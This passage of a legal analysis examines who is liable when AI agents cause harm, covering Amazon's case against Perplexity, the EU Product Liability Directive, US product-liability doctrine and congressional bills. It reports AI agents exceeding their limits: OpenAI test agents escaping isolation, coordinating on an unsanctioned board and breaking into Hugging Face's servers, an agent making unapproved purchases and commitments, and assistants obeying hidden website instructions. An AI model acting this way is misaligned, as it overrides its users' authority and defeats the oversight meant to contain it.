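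In March 2026 the district court decided that it probably was not. Frankfurt Kurnit quotes the court's finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The court relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their logins with that company. It issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's agent out of Amazon's customer accounts while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

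The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August. It found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. It also concluded that the user was gaining access with the assistant's help, rather than Perplexity gaining access through the assistant. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Because the CFAA is also a criminal statute, the judges resolved doubts about its meaning in Perplexity's favour. They were concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping an agent enter the site.

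The court held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, not that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. It said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them instead. A user who sends an agent to a site that bans agents could at least lose their account there.

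The ruling also depends on where the software runs. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. The tool server used by the traveller's assistant sends commands straight to the carmaker's API, so its operator could not rely on Comet's defence if the carmaker had told the operator to stop. A deployer that runs an agent's browser in its own data centre might also be unable to use that defence, even if the agent made the same clicks as Comet.

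The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the ruling makes it very uncertain when an agent's operator has to answer for what the agent does. It argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The criticism is reasonable because Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the site. A user who asked for batteries might not know which pages the assistant opened to find them. However, the CFAA is a law against hacking, and a court could still give more weight to Perplexity's control in a negligence or contract case.

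On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that the court misunderstood how Comet works, the August ruling may help Perplexity less.

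Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

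Platforms have legitimate reasons to control agents, such as preventing fraud and protecting accounts. But Constantin also reports Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalisation built into its shopping pages, and Frankfurt Kurnit warns that a veto over agents could protect a platform's advertising business while limiting consumer choice. Requiring agents to identify themselves would be a smaller restriction than letting platforms ban them, and it would give investigators a record of which purchases an agent made. It would also make agents easier to block, so developers have little reason to identify their agents voluntarily while platforms can still refuse them.

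## When the makers of the agent, the connection or the device are responsible

The cyclist could sue over a defective product instead of claiming negligence. How careful the maker was matters much less in a product claim. The assistant, the tool server and the car may each count as a product, so several makers could be liable for one accident. Each maker may reply that its own part did exactly what it should.

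### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a day earlier than in the original text. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so one accident could involve a car under the old rules and an assistant under the new ones. A big enough software update can make an old product count as new, which might happen if a carmaker adds remote driving to cars it sold years ago.

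The Directive doesn't bind the UK, so suppose the traveller's car hits the cyclist in Berlin in 2027 and all the products involved are new. The cyclist must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

Software is a product under the Directive, even if it runs in the cloud. The recitals, an explanatory preamble that appears in full in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), add that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. In the traveller's case, the roles would probably be:

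| Party | Likely position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Deployer | Manufacturer of the assistant, because it sells the assistant under its own name |
| Model developer | Manufacturer of a component, the model |
| Tool-server operator | Manufacturer of a component if the deployer or carmaker built the server into its product; otherwise manufacturer of its own software |
| Carmaker | Manufacturer of the car |
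| Traveller | None, as a private user |

A manufacturer is liable for defective components that it built into its product, as well as for its own work, so the deployer can't avoid the cyclist's claim by blaming the model developer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries. If the model developer is outside the EU, the cyclist can still sue the European company whose name is on the assistant. If the branded manufacturer is outside the EU, the cyclist can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU, if it has one.

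### Who connected the assistant to the car

The carmaker may be liable for the assistant too. The recitals list a voice assistant that controls other products as an example of a "related service", a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions. Such a service counts as a component of the product only if it is within the manufacturer's control, meaning that the manufacturer supplied it, or authorised or consented to the connection. A manufacturer does not consent just by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others.

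Waymo put its Gemini-based assistant into its own vans, so under these rules it would be liable for defects in the assistant as well as the van. Tesla's liability is less clear when an owner connects a chatbot through Teslemetry. Publishing the Fleet API only makes the connection possible, but developers have to register their applications with Tesla before using the API, and a court might treat that registration as authorisation.

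A company can also become the manufacturer of somebody else's product by substantially modifying it. For example, a business that sold Corollas converted like the one in Ramabadran and colleagues' driving tests, without Toyota's involvement, would count as their manufacturer. It could still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the conversion didn't affect, such as an airbag.

### What makes a product defective

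A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the recitals, courts should consider what the public at large may expect, so a product can meet its maker's specification and still be defective. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse in concentration. Warnings alone cannot make an unsafe product safe, so telling users in the deployer's terms to check every destination would not be enough.

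Courts must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with this one. The recitals mention smart homes, and much the same reasoning applies to a car that accepts commands from outside software. Its maker can expect some of those commands to be mistaken, and a court could find the car defective because it carries them out too readily.

The manufacturer's responsibility can continue long after the sale. Manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market, unless the defect came from software, updates or related services within their control. If the deployer switches the assistant to a newer model in June and the new model confuses two station entrances, the deployer can't escape liability by showing that the assistant was safe in May. Nor can a carmaker use this defence if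 it fails to supply a necessary safety update, though it would have a defence if it had supplied the update and the owner had not installed it.

According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But manufacturers have a "development risk" defence if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was in their control. This might protect a deployer from liability for a completely new kind of failure. It is unlikely to help when a model misreads a place name or follows hidden instructions on a website, since developers already know that language models are prone to both.

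### Obtaining the logs

The Directive helps claimants obtain the companies' records. If the cyclist presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. They can also require a company to present its evidence in an understandable form, so the cyclist might receive a timeline of the trip instead of raw logs.

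These rules apply only between the parties to the case, and national law determines whether a claimant can get evidence from anyone else. If the cyclist sued only the carmaker, they might not be able to get the deployer's records. It may therefore be worth suing every company in the chain.

A court must presume that a product was defective if any of these is true:

- The defendant failed to disclose evidence when required to.
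- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. According to the recitals, this includes lacking a logging function that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. In complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the cyclist only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely for the court to presume it. The cyclist doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is difficult. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

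If the car drove into a cyclist who was in plain view, a court might well find an obvious malfunction. But if it drove correctly to coordinates in a cycle lane, no single product obviously malfunctioned, so the cyclist would probably need the presumption for complex cases. That presumption would be less useful if the logs were consistent with a fault in either the assistant or the car, like the ambiguous logs that Zhu and Pu built. The cyclist might then be unable to show that either product in particular was likely to be defective, even if one of them must have been.

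### Several makers and one injury

Liability under the Directive is joint and several, so the cyclist can claim the whole sum from any liable company, and national law determines how the companies divide it. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component can agree by contract not to recover the cost from that company. A small tool-server operator might want such a term before letting a carmaker build its server into a car, though the cyclist could still sue the operator directly.

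A third party's contribution doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. Suppose text that an attacker hid on a parking website makes the assistant send the car into the cycle lane. If the assistant was defective because it obeyed such text, the deployer still owes the cyclist full compensation. The same is true if the traveller helped cause the accident by switching off confirmations. But the traveller and the cyclist can each receive less compensation if they were themselves at fault.

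The European Union also prohibits contract terms that limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. A cap in the deployer's terms would therefore not stop the traveller from claiming full compensation for an injury.

### Losses outside the Directive

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. Only individuals can claim. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, so a courier could claim for a broken leg but not for a bicycle used only for deliveries. Data is excluded even if the person used it only partly for work. Damage to the defective product itself is also excluded.

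Many of the mistakes that agents make today fall outside these categories. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the £1,400 parking permit that the traveller's assistant bought by mistake. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and the Directive wouldn't change that. PocketOS couldn't have used the Directive to claim for its deleted database, because it is a company and the data was commercial. If an assistant unlocks a car and somebody steals a bag from it, the Directive may not help, because it covers damaged or destroyed property but doesn't mention theft.

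Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a tool server would normally be protected, but a business that builds that server into a commercial assistant is liable for the server's defects. Software loses the exemption if its supplier charges for it, or asks for personal data and uses that data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

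For other losses, claimants must rely on national contract and negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

### National laws that are not ready

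A directive normally takes effect through national laws, and member states have to pass theirs for this one by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the law had passed. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

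Delay could give a cyclist hit in Vienna in January a harder case than one hit in Berlin. An individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. But courts have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from a state that missed the deadline.

Some national differences will remain after every country has passed its law. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make the presumption for complex cases easier to use. The Directive doesn't expressly allow that variation, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

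### Whether American law treats software as a product

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of that law, defines a product as tangible personal property, but other things count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Courts have long struggled to decide whether information is a product. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court treated an airport approach chart as a defective product because its two views used different scales. Ten years later, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the same court held that a mushroom guide was not a product, even though readers who relied on it had become seriously ill. The court compared charts to compasses and the guide to a book on how to use a compass.

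A tool server that converts "north entrance" into coordinates is more like the chart, since a machine uses its output to navigate. But in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court found that a program for assessing whether defendants should be released before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. The program wasn't sold commercially, and it only gave judges information. A commercial agent that sends commands to a car differs on both points.

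The best-known ruling on generative AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

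The ruling does not bind other courts, but its distinction would probably help the cyclist, because a command that moves a car is easier to separate from ideas and expression than a conversation is. A proposed federal law, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products.

### Design defects, warnings and misuse

The Restatement recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly fitted brake. A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. A product can also be defective because of inadequate warnings or instructions. If the assistant and the car both follow their specifications, neither has a manufacturing defect, but either may still have a design defect.

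Many courts decide whether a design was reasonable using the risk-utility test, which compares the design's risks with its benefits and with the cost of a safer alternative. Suppose the deployer could check each destination against a map of cycle lanes for one cent per trip. If the check would prevent one injury per million trips, and an average injury costs $100,000, its expected benefit is $100,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or ten cents per trip. The check is worth ten times its cost, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. The parties would probably dispute every figure.

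Requiring confirmation of every action is a less attractive alternative, because it would slow the assistant and encourage people to approve without reading. Some states apply another test, either as well or instead, which is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test might favour the cyclist, since few people expect a car to stop in a cycle lane because of a mistake in an app.

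Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes using the agent's log to decide whether its design was defective. A court would examine the harmful step and ask whether it served the user's goal and was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent asked for confirmation before any high-stakes action. If the agent pursued a goal of its own, Yao would make the developer strictly liable for a design defect. If it pursued the user's goal by unauthorised means, liability would depend on who controlled those means.

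In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, and argues that the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if it set no spending cap and required no confirmation. The cycle lane example probably belongs in the same category, because the traveller wanted the car at the entrance but never chose the exact spot.

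Yao's test helps to separate the user's responsibility from that of the companies, but it is less helpful for choosing between the companies because it doesn't explain when the tool provider should pay instead of the deployer. The deployer's log might include the model's request for "north entrance" but not how the tool server determined the coordinates. Yao suggests that courts could draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep proper logs, which would give each company a reason to record its own part.

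Teslemetry's advice to keep command approval on would help the company if an owner ignored it and then sued, but it would help less against a claim by the cyclist, who never saw it. The Restatement also does not treat a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design.

Makers also have to consider foreseeable misuse. A user in a hurry might tell the assistant to have the vehicle wait "right outside the door", where stopping is illegal. This is easy to predict, so the deployer would struggle to argue that the user's request excused a design that didn't check whether stopping was allowed. The deployer would have a better defence if the user had deliberately disabled such a check.

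### The component-parts doctrine

American law protects many component sellers from liability. Under the Restatement, the seller is liable if the component itself is defective and causes harm. Otherwise, the seller is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

In *Zaza v. Marquess and Nell* (1996), a company built a steel tank to a customer's specifications for use in a coffee factory. The finished system lacked safety devices, and hot water burned a worker. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the tank itself wasn't defective and others were responsible for the safety devices.

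The doctrine could protect a model developer that sells access to a general-purpose model and has nothing to do with the car, but the protection would weaken if its engineers helped the deployer design the connection. In *Garcia*, the judge let the claim against Google as a component manufacturer proceed because the complaint alleged that Google had supplied the underlying model and substantially participated in integrating it into the app. The case settled before any court tested those allegations at trial.

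The EU Directive reaches a similar result by giving a component manufacturer a defence if it proves that the finished product's defect came from that product's design or from instructions given by the finished product's manufacturer. In Europe the model developer would have to prove this, whereas in the United States the claimant would normally have to prove that the developer participated in the integration.

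The US Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a case under maritime law. Companies had sold the Navy equipment that needed asbestos parts to work, and the Navy added the asbestos later. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn about the danger from an added part if its product requires that part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A carmaker would probably not have this duty for an AI assistant, because a car works without one, but a company selling a robot that can't operate without outside control software might have it.

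### A dangerous combination of working products

Suppose the model correctly sends "north entrance" as the destination. The tool server returns the nearest point on a public road, as documented, and that point is in a cycle lane. The car accepts any destination on a public road, so it drives there and stops. A cyclist comes round a bend and hits the car. Every program has followed its specification, so the cyclist has to argue that at least one specification was unsafe.

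The strongest claim is usually against the deployer. It chose to offer the combination and could have tested it. Under the Directive, it is also responsible for the tool server if it built the server into the assistant. It could have shown the traveller a map before sending the car. Even if it didn't know how the car handled destinations, it could have found out before offering the connection. American law would not treat it as an uninvolved supplier, because it did the integration itself.

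The argument is weaker if the user made the connection. A chatbot company that lets people add any tool server can't test them all, and merely allowing a connection is not consent under the Directive. The cyclist would have to show that the chatbot itself was unsafe, for example because it could send commands to unfamiliar machines without asking for confirmation. A court would then have to decide whether the company should have foreseen that people would connect cars. That is hard to deny now that Teslemetry advertises such connections.

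The tool-server operator has less of an excuse than a supplier of general-purpose parts. Its server exists to connect assistants to cars, and it alone saw both the words "north entrance" and the coordinates. "Nearest point on a public road" is a poor rule for choosing where a car should stop, and a map of stopping restrictions is an obvious alternative. The operator could reasonably say that it expected the car to reject unsafe places if the carmaker had promised that the car would. Without that promise, the operator relied on a check that it had no reason to think existed.

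Suing the tool-server operator may be less useful to the cyclist if the operator is a small, uninsured business. Under the Directive, the cyclist could instead claim the whole sum from the deployer or the carmaker if that company's own product was also defective.

The model developer has the best defence because the model passed on the traveller's words accurately and had no information about the road. The developer could reasonably be held responsible if the model had been given a map with the cycle lane and had ignored it, since the fault would lie in the model.

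The cyclist's complaint against the carmaker would be that a self-driving car should recognise a cycle lane and refuse to stop there, whoever chose the destination. Carmakers can fairly say they can't inspect every program that sends commands to their cars, but the cyclist would not be holding them responsible for the assistant's mistake. A person could make the same mistake by tapping the wrong spot on a map, so refusing illegal stopping places would protect cyclists from human errors too. The mistakes of others don't necessarily excuse a carmaker. In 2025, for instance, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver was also at fault.

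The case against the carmaker is much weaker when an agent unlocks a car on the wrong street. A car that opens for a correctly signed command does what its owner would normally want, and it has no obvious way to distinguish the courier from a thief. The carmaker could reduce the risk by offering narrower permissions, such as access for one delivery, and a claimant might present that as a reasonable alternative design. But the owner and the deployer know what the agent needs to do, so they are better placed to limit its access.

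The accident could also happen without a defect in any of the products. If the city painted the cycle lane that morning, no map would show it yet. If fresh snow then hid the markings, the car's cameras could not have detected the lane either. The cyclist would be just as badly hurt but might have no claim against any of the makers.

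## Harm that existing law may leave unpaid, and proposals to cover it

Negligence law has always left some losses with the injured person, because it makes other people pay only if they were careless. AI agents could make such losses more common in three ways:

- Everyone may have taken reasonable care. A deployer might test an assistant on 100,000 trips without finding a dangerous destination, and the next trip might still end in one.
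- The claimant may be unable to prove a defect. If the logs fit a fault in the assistant and a fault in the car equally well, a court may find neither product defective.
- The law may require an intent that no human had. An agent might break into a company's computers while pursuing a harmless goal. A person who did this could go to prison, but nobody at the agent's developer may have wanted it to happen.

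*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a small case in which precautions failed. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite OpenAI's safeguards against unapproved purchases. Haykel concludes that agents can cause harm even when nobody was grossly negligent. The case doesn't prove that OpenAI took reasonable care, which is a higher standard, but it shows how a victim could face a company that had taken respectable precautions.

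### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate and about 700 had carried out the attack. No human told them to, as Stan (2026) points out in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*

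The chain here was short because OpenAI had developed the models and was running the agents itself, with no customer or outside tool server to blame. Even so, it isn't obvious which law OpenAI broke. The CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, requires intent, and a company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it.

The first lawsuit instead relies on a California computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly enters a computer system without permission or causes such an entry. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the suit against OpenAI on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

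AB 316 removes one defense, but a plaintiff must still prove the knowledge that the computer crime law requires. LASST therefore argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI may also dispute whether AB 316 applies, because its text refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST.

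California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. It avoids the problem of intent by accusing OpenAI of misleading people about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal wrong that covers conduct endangering the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). If some of those incidents came before July, as the complaint suggests, OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in, and the break-in would be a poor example of harm without fault. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

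California wants the court to order changes, take away profits and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. None of this would compensate Hugging Face for the cost of repairing its systems. Hugging Face could bring its own claim, but American courts often refuse to award compensation for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence, so it could still bear the loss even if the defendant is at fault and pays a penalty.

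Anthropic also considers the law unsettled. It warned investors that it could face large and unpredictable claims if its agents cause harm while acting for users, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The company also said it was uncertain whether its contracts would protect it. Companies selling shares have a reason to list every risk they can think of, because disclosure helps protect them from shareholder lawsuits. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's October filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. The warning shows only that Anthropic's lawyers could not rule out large claims, which may still be unlikely.

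### Whether current law is enough

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent as telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

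There is a good case for relying on courts and existing law rather than detailed new rules for AI. Legislators can't foresee every way an agent may fail, and a detailed rule about today's agents could be out of date within a year. A court decides after the harm, when it can examine the facts and apply an existing standard such as reasonable care. Companies also know their systems better than a regulator does, and the threat of paying damages lets them choose the precautions that work best. The tribunal that ruled against Air Canada over its chatbot needed no special AI law, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects English law to cope largely without one.

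Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, is flexible enough for new and complex situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But he also said that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

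Bessent assumes that the creators are liable, which is the point in dispute. Stanciuc also reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears an agent could do something criminal by human standards without anyone being liable. This concern is most convincing for criminal law. In civil cases, a developer that ignored known warnings can be negligent whatever its agents were trying to do. Weil's concern still applies when a developer took reasonable precautions and they failed, and nobody yet has good figures on how often that happens.

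Voluntary promises don't ensure that injured people are compensated. AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House in September. President Trump called them "morally binding", but an injured person cannot sue to enforce a moral commitment.

### Arguments about strict liability

Strict liability would compensate more victims because they wouldn't have to show that a company made a careless decision. It would also make each company consider the full cost of its accidents when it decides how widely to offer an agent. Under negligence law, a deployer that takes reasonable care can double its number of trips, and roughly double the injuries, without paying for any of those injuries.

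A useful product can stay on the market under strict liability if the deployer raises its price, although critics fear that such liability would keep useful products off the market. Suppose users would pay up to £10 for a trip, the deployer charges £3 and makes £1 profit, and accidents cost an average of £2 per trip. If the deployer had to pay for every accident, it would lose £1 per trip at its current price. Raising the price to £5 would restore its profit and still leave users £5 better off. The higher price would drive the product off the market only if users valued it at less than its full cost, including the accidents.

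The objection is stronger when a developer cannot raise its price. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may earn nothing from most of the people who use it, and cannot supervise them. Courts may also award damages that exceed the harm, and some of a product's benefits may go to people who don't pay for it. Strict liability could then discourage a product that does more good than harm.

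Strict liability might also make developers pay for their users' choices. If the traveller deliberately disables a safety check and orders the car onto a pavement, it seems unfair to make the model developer pay for the result. A strict liability law can exclude deliberate misuse. Protecting developers from claims about foreseeable misuse is harder, because almost any misuse of a general-purpose model can look foreseeable afterwards.

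Several Republican senators at the September hearing stressed the need to compete with China. Liability for harm in the United States could apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones, so it would not necessarily favour Chinese companies in the US market. It might still leave American companies with less money for research or make them slower to release new models.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

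Economists who study law often recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose the traveller's assistant sometimes unlocks the car on the wrong street, and the resulting thefts cost an average of £10 per car each year. The precautions available might be:

| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Theft prevented | Cost plus remaining theft |
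|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | £0 | £0 | £10 |
| Traveller | Checks a map before every unlocking | £12 of time | £8 | £14 |
| Deployer | Compares the car's position with the delivery address | £1 | £7 | £4 |
| Carmaker | Offers permissions that cover one delivery | £3 | £8 | £5 |

The deployer should act because its check brings the total down to £4. The carmaker's permissions would prevent £1 more theft than the check but cost £2 more. If the law left the whole loss with the traveller, they would rationally accept £10 of theft rather than spend £12 to prevent £8 of it. The traveller could in principle pay the deployer to add its check, but one customer can seldom arrange that.

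Negligence and strict liability would both give the deployer a reason to spend the £1, provided that the courts recognised the check as reasonable. The traveller would bear the remaining £3 loss under negligence, because the deployer had taken reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the deployer would pay it and could add it to the price.

Strict liability also encourages the deployer to find precautions that no court has considered. If a new check would cost 50p and prevent another £2 of theft, a deployer that pays for every theft has an immediate reason to add it. But full compensation might make travellers less careful, so a court should be able to reduce the award of someone who ignored an obvious danger.

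Who can prevent harm most cheaply depends on the type of harm. The carmaker is best placed to fix late braking, and Railway was best placed to delay the PocketOS deletion. Real costs are harder to estimate than in these examples, and a small company may be able to prevent harm most cheaply but be unable to pay for the harm if it occurs.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a broader version of the test for agents that operate users' online accounts. They assign responsibility to the party best able to prevent, monitor or control a risk:

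- The agent's provider is responsible if the agent exceeds its permission or operates unsafely under the provider's control, or if the provider fails to keep required logs.
- The platform is responsible for carelessness in its basic login and interface security, and for excluding approved agents unfairly.
- The user is responsible for unlawful instructions, for intentionally authorising a malicious agent, and for knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations.
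- An independent certifier, which would approve agents before platforms had to admit them, is responsible for corrupt or grossly negligent reviews.

In the traveller's case, this would make the deployer mainly responsible for an unwanted unlocking. The user's share of responsibility is narrow, because a traveller who only gave a vague instruction would not be responsible. But the list omits the model developer and a bystander's injuries, and it leaves unclear who pays when every party has met its duties.

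Zhang and Xu's economic model is about who should control access to accounts, and they acknowledge that it doesn't produce a unique liability rule. In their simulations, certified access did better than giving full control to either platforms or users in 13 of 14 versions of the model. Because they chose the numbers to illustrate their argument, the results support certification only modestly and don't test the liability list.

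### Four bills in Congress

Four American proposals would fill different parts of the gap. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would answer | For what | On what proof | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers of agents | Hacking | An operator's knowledge, or a developer's lack of reasonable safeguards | Introduced in the Senate by 1 October 2026 |
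| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm their agents cause | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Injury, property damage, emotional distress, and financial or reputational loss | Carelessness, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
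| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Providers of consumer agents, and large platforms | Breach of duties to users or of access rules | A breach, in a case brought by a regulator | Introduced on 21 July 2026 and before the Senate Commerce Committee |

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy addresses intent. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and create criminal and civil liability, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed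 to take reasonable precautions against hacking.

Most developers of advanced models already know that their models can find software flaws, so courts would mainly have to decide whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. That is close to the test for negligence, but under the bill a developer could also face criminal penalties, and Murphy says executives could go to prison. A developer can fairly object that criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. The bill would also give a victim no claim against a developer whose reasonable precautions failed, and it would not help a cyclist, since nobody hacked the car.

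Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes further on that point, because it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as making it easier for third parties to sue developers. A cyclist is a third party, so this proposal comes closest to covering an accident that nobody's carelessness caused. It is also the proposal most open to the objections to strict liability, especially if a developer had to pay for harm that resulted from a deployer connecting the system to a car in an unusual way.

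The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products under federal law. A developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, however careful it was. A person claiming careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. But a court could infer a defect without identifying it if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes did not fully explain this one. That would help a cyclist who had only incomplete logs, though less so if either the assistant or the car could have caused the accident.

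The bill counts financial loss as harm, so the traveller could try to claim for an unwanted £1,400 parking permit. It also invalidates contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. But only government lawyers, individuals and groups of individuals can sue under it. A company such as PocketOS or Hugging Face apparently could not sue in its own name, although the bill's headings mention harm to businesses.

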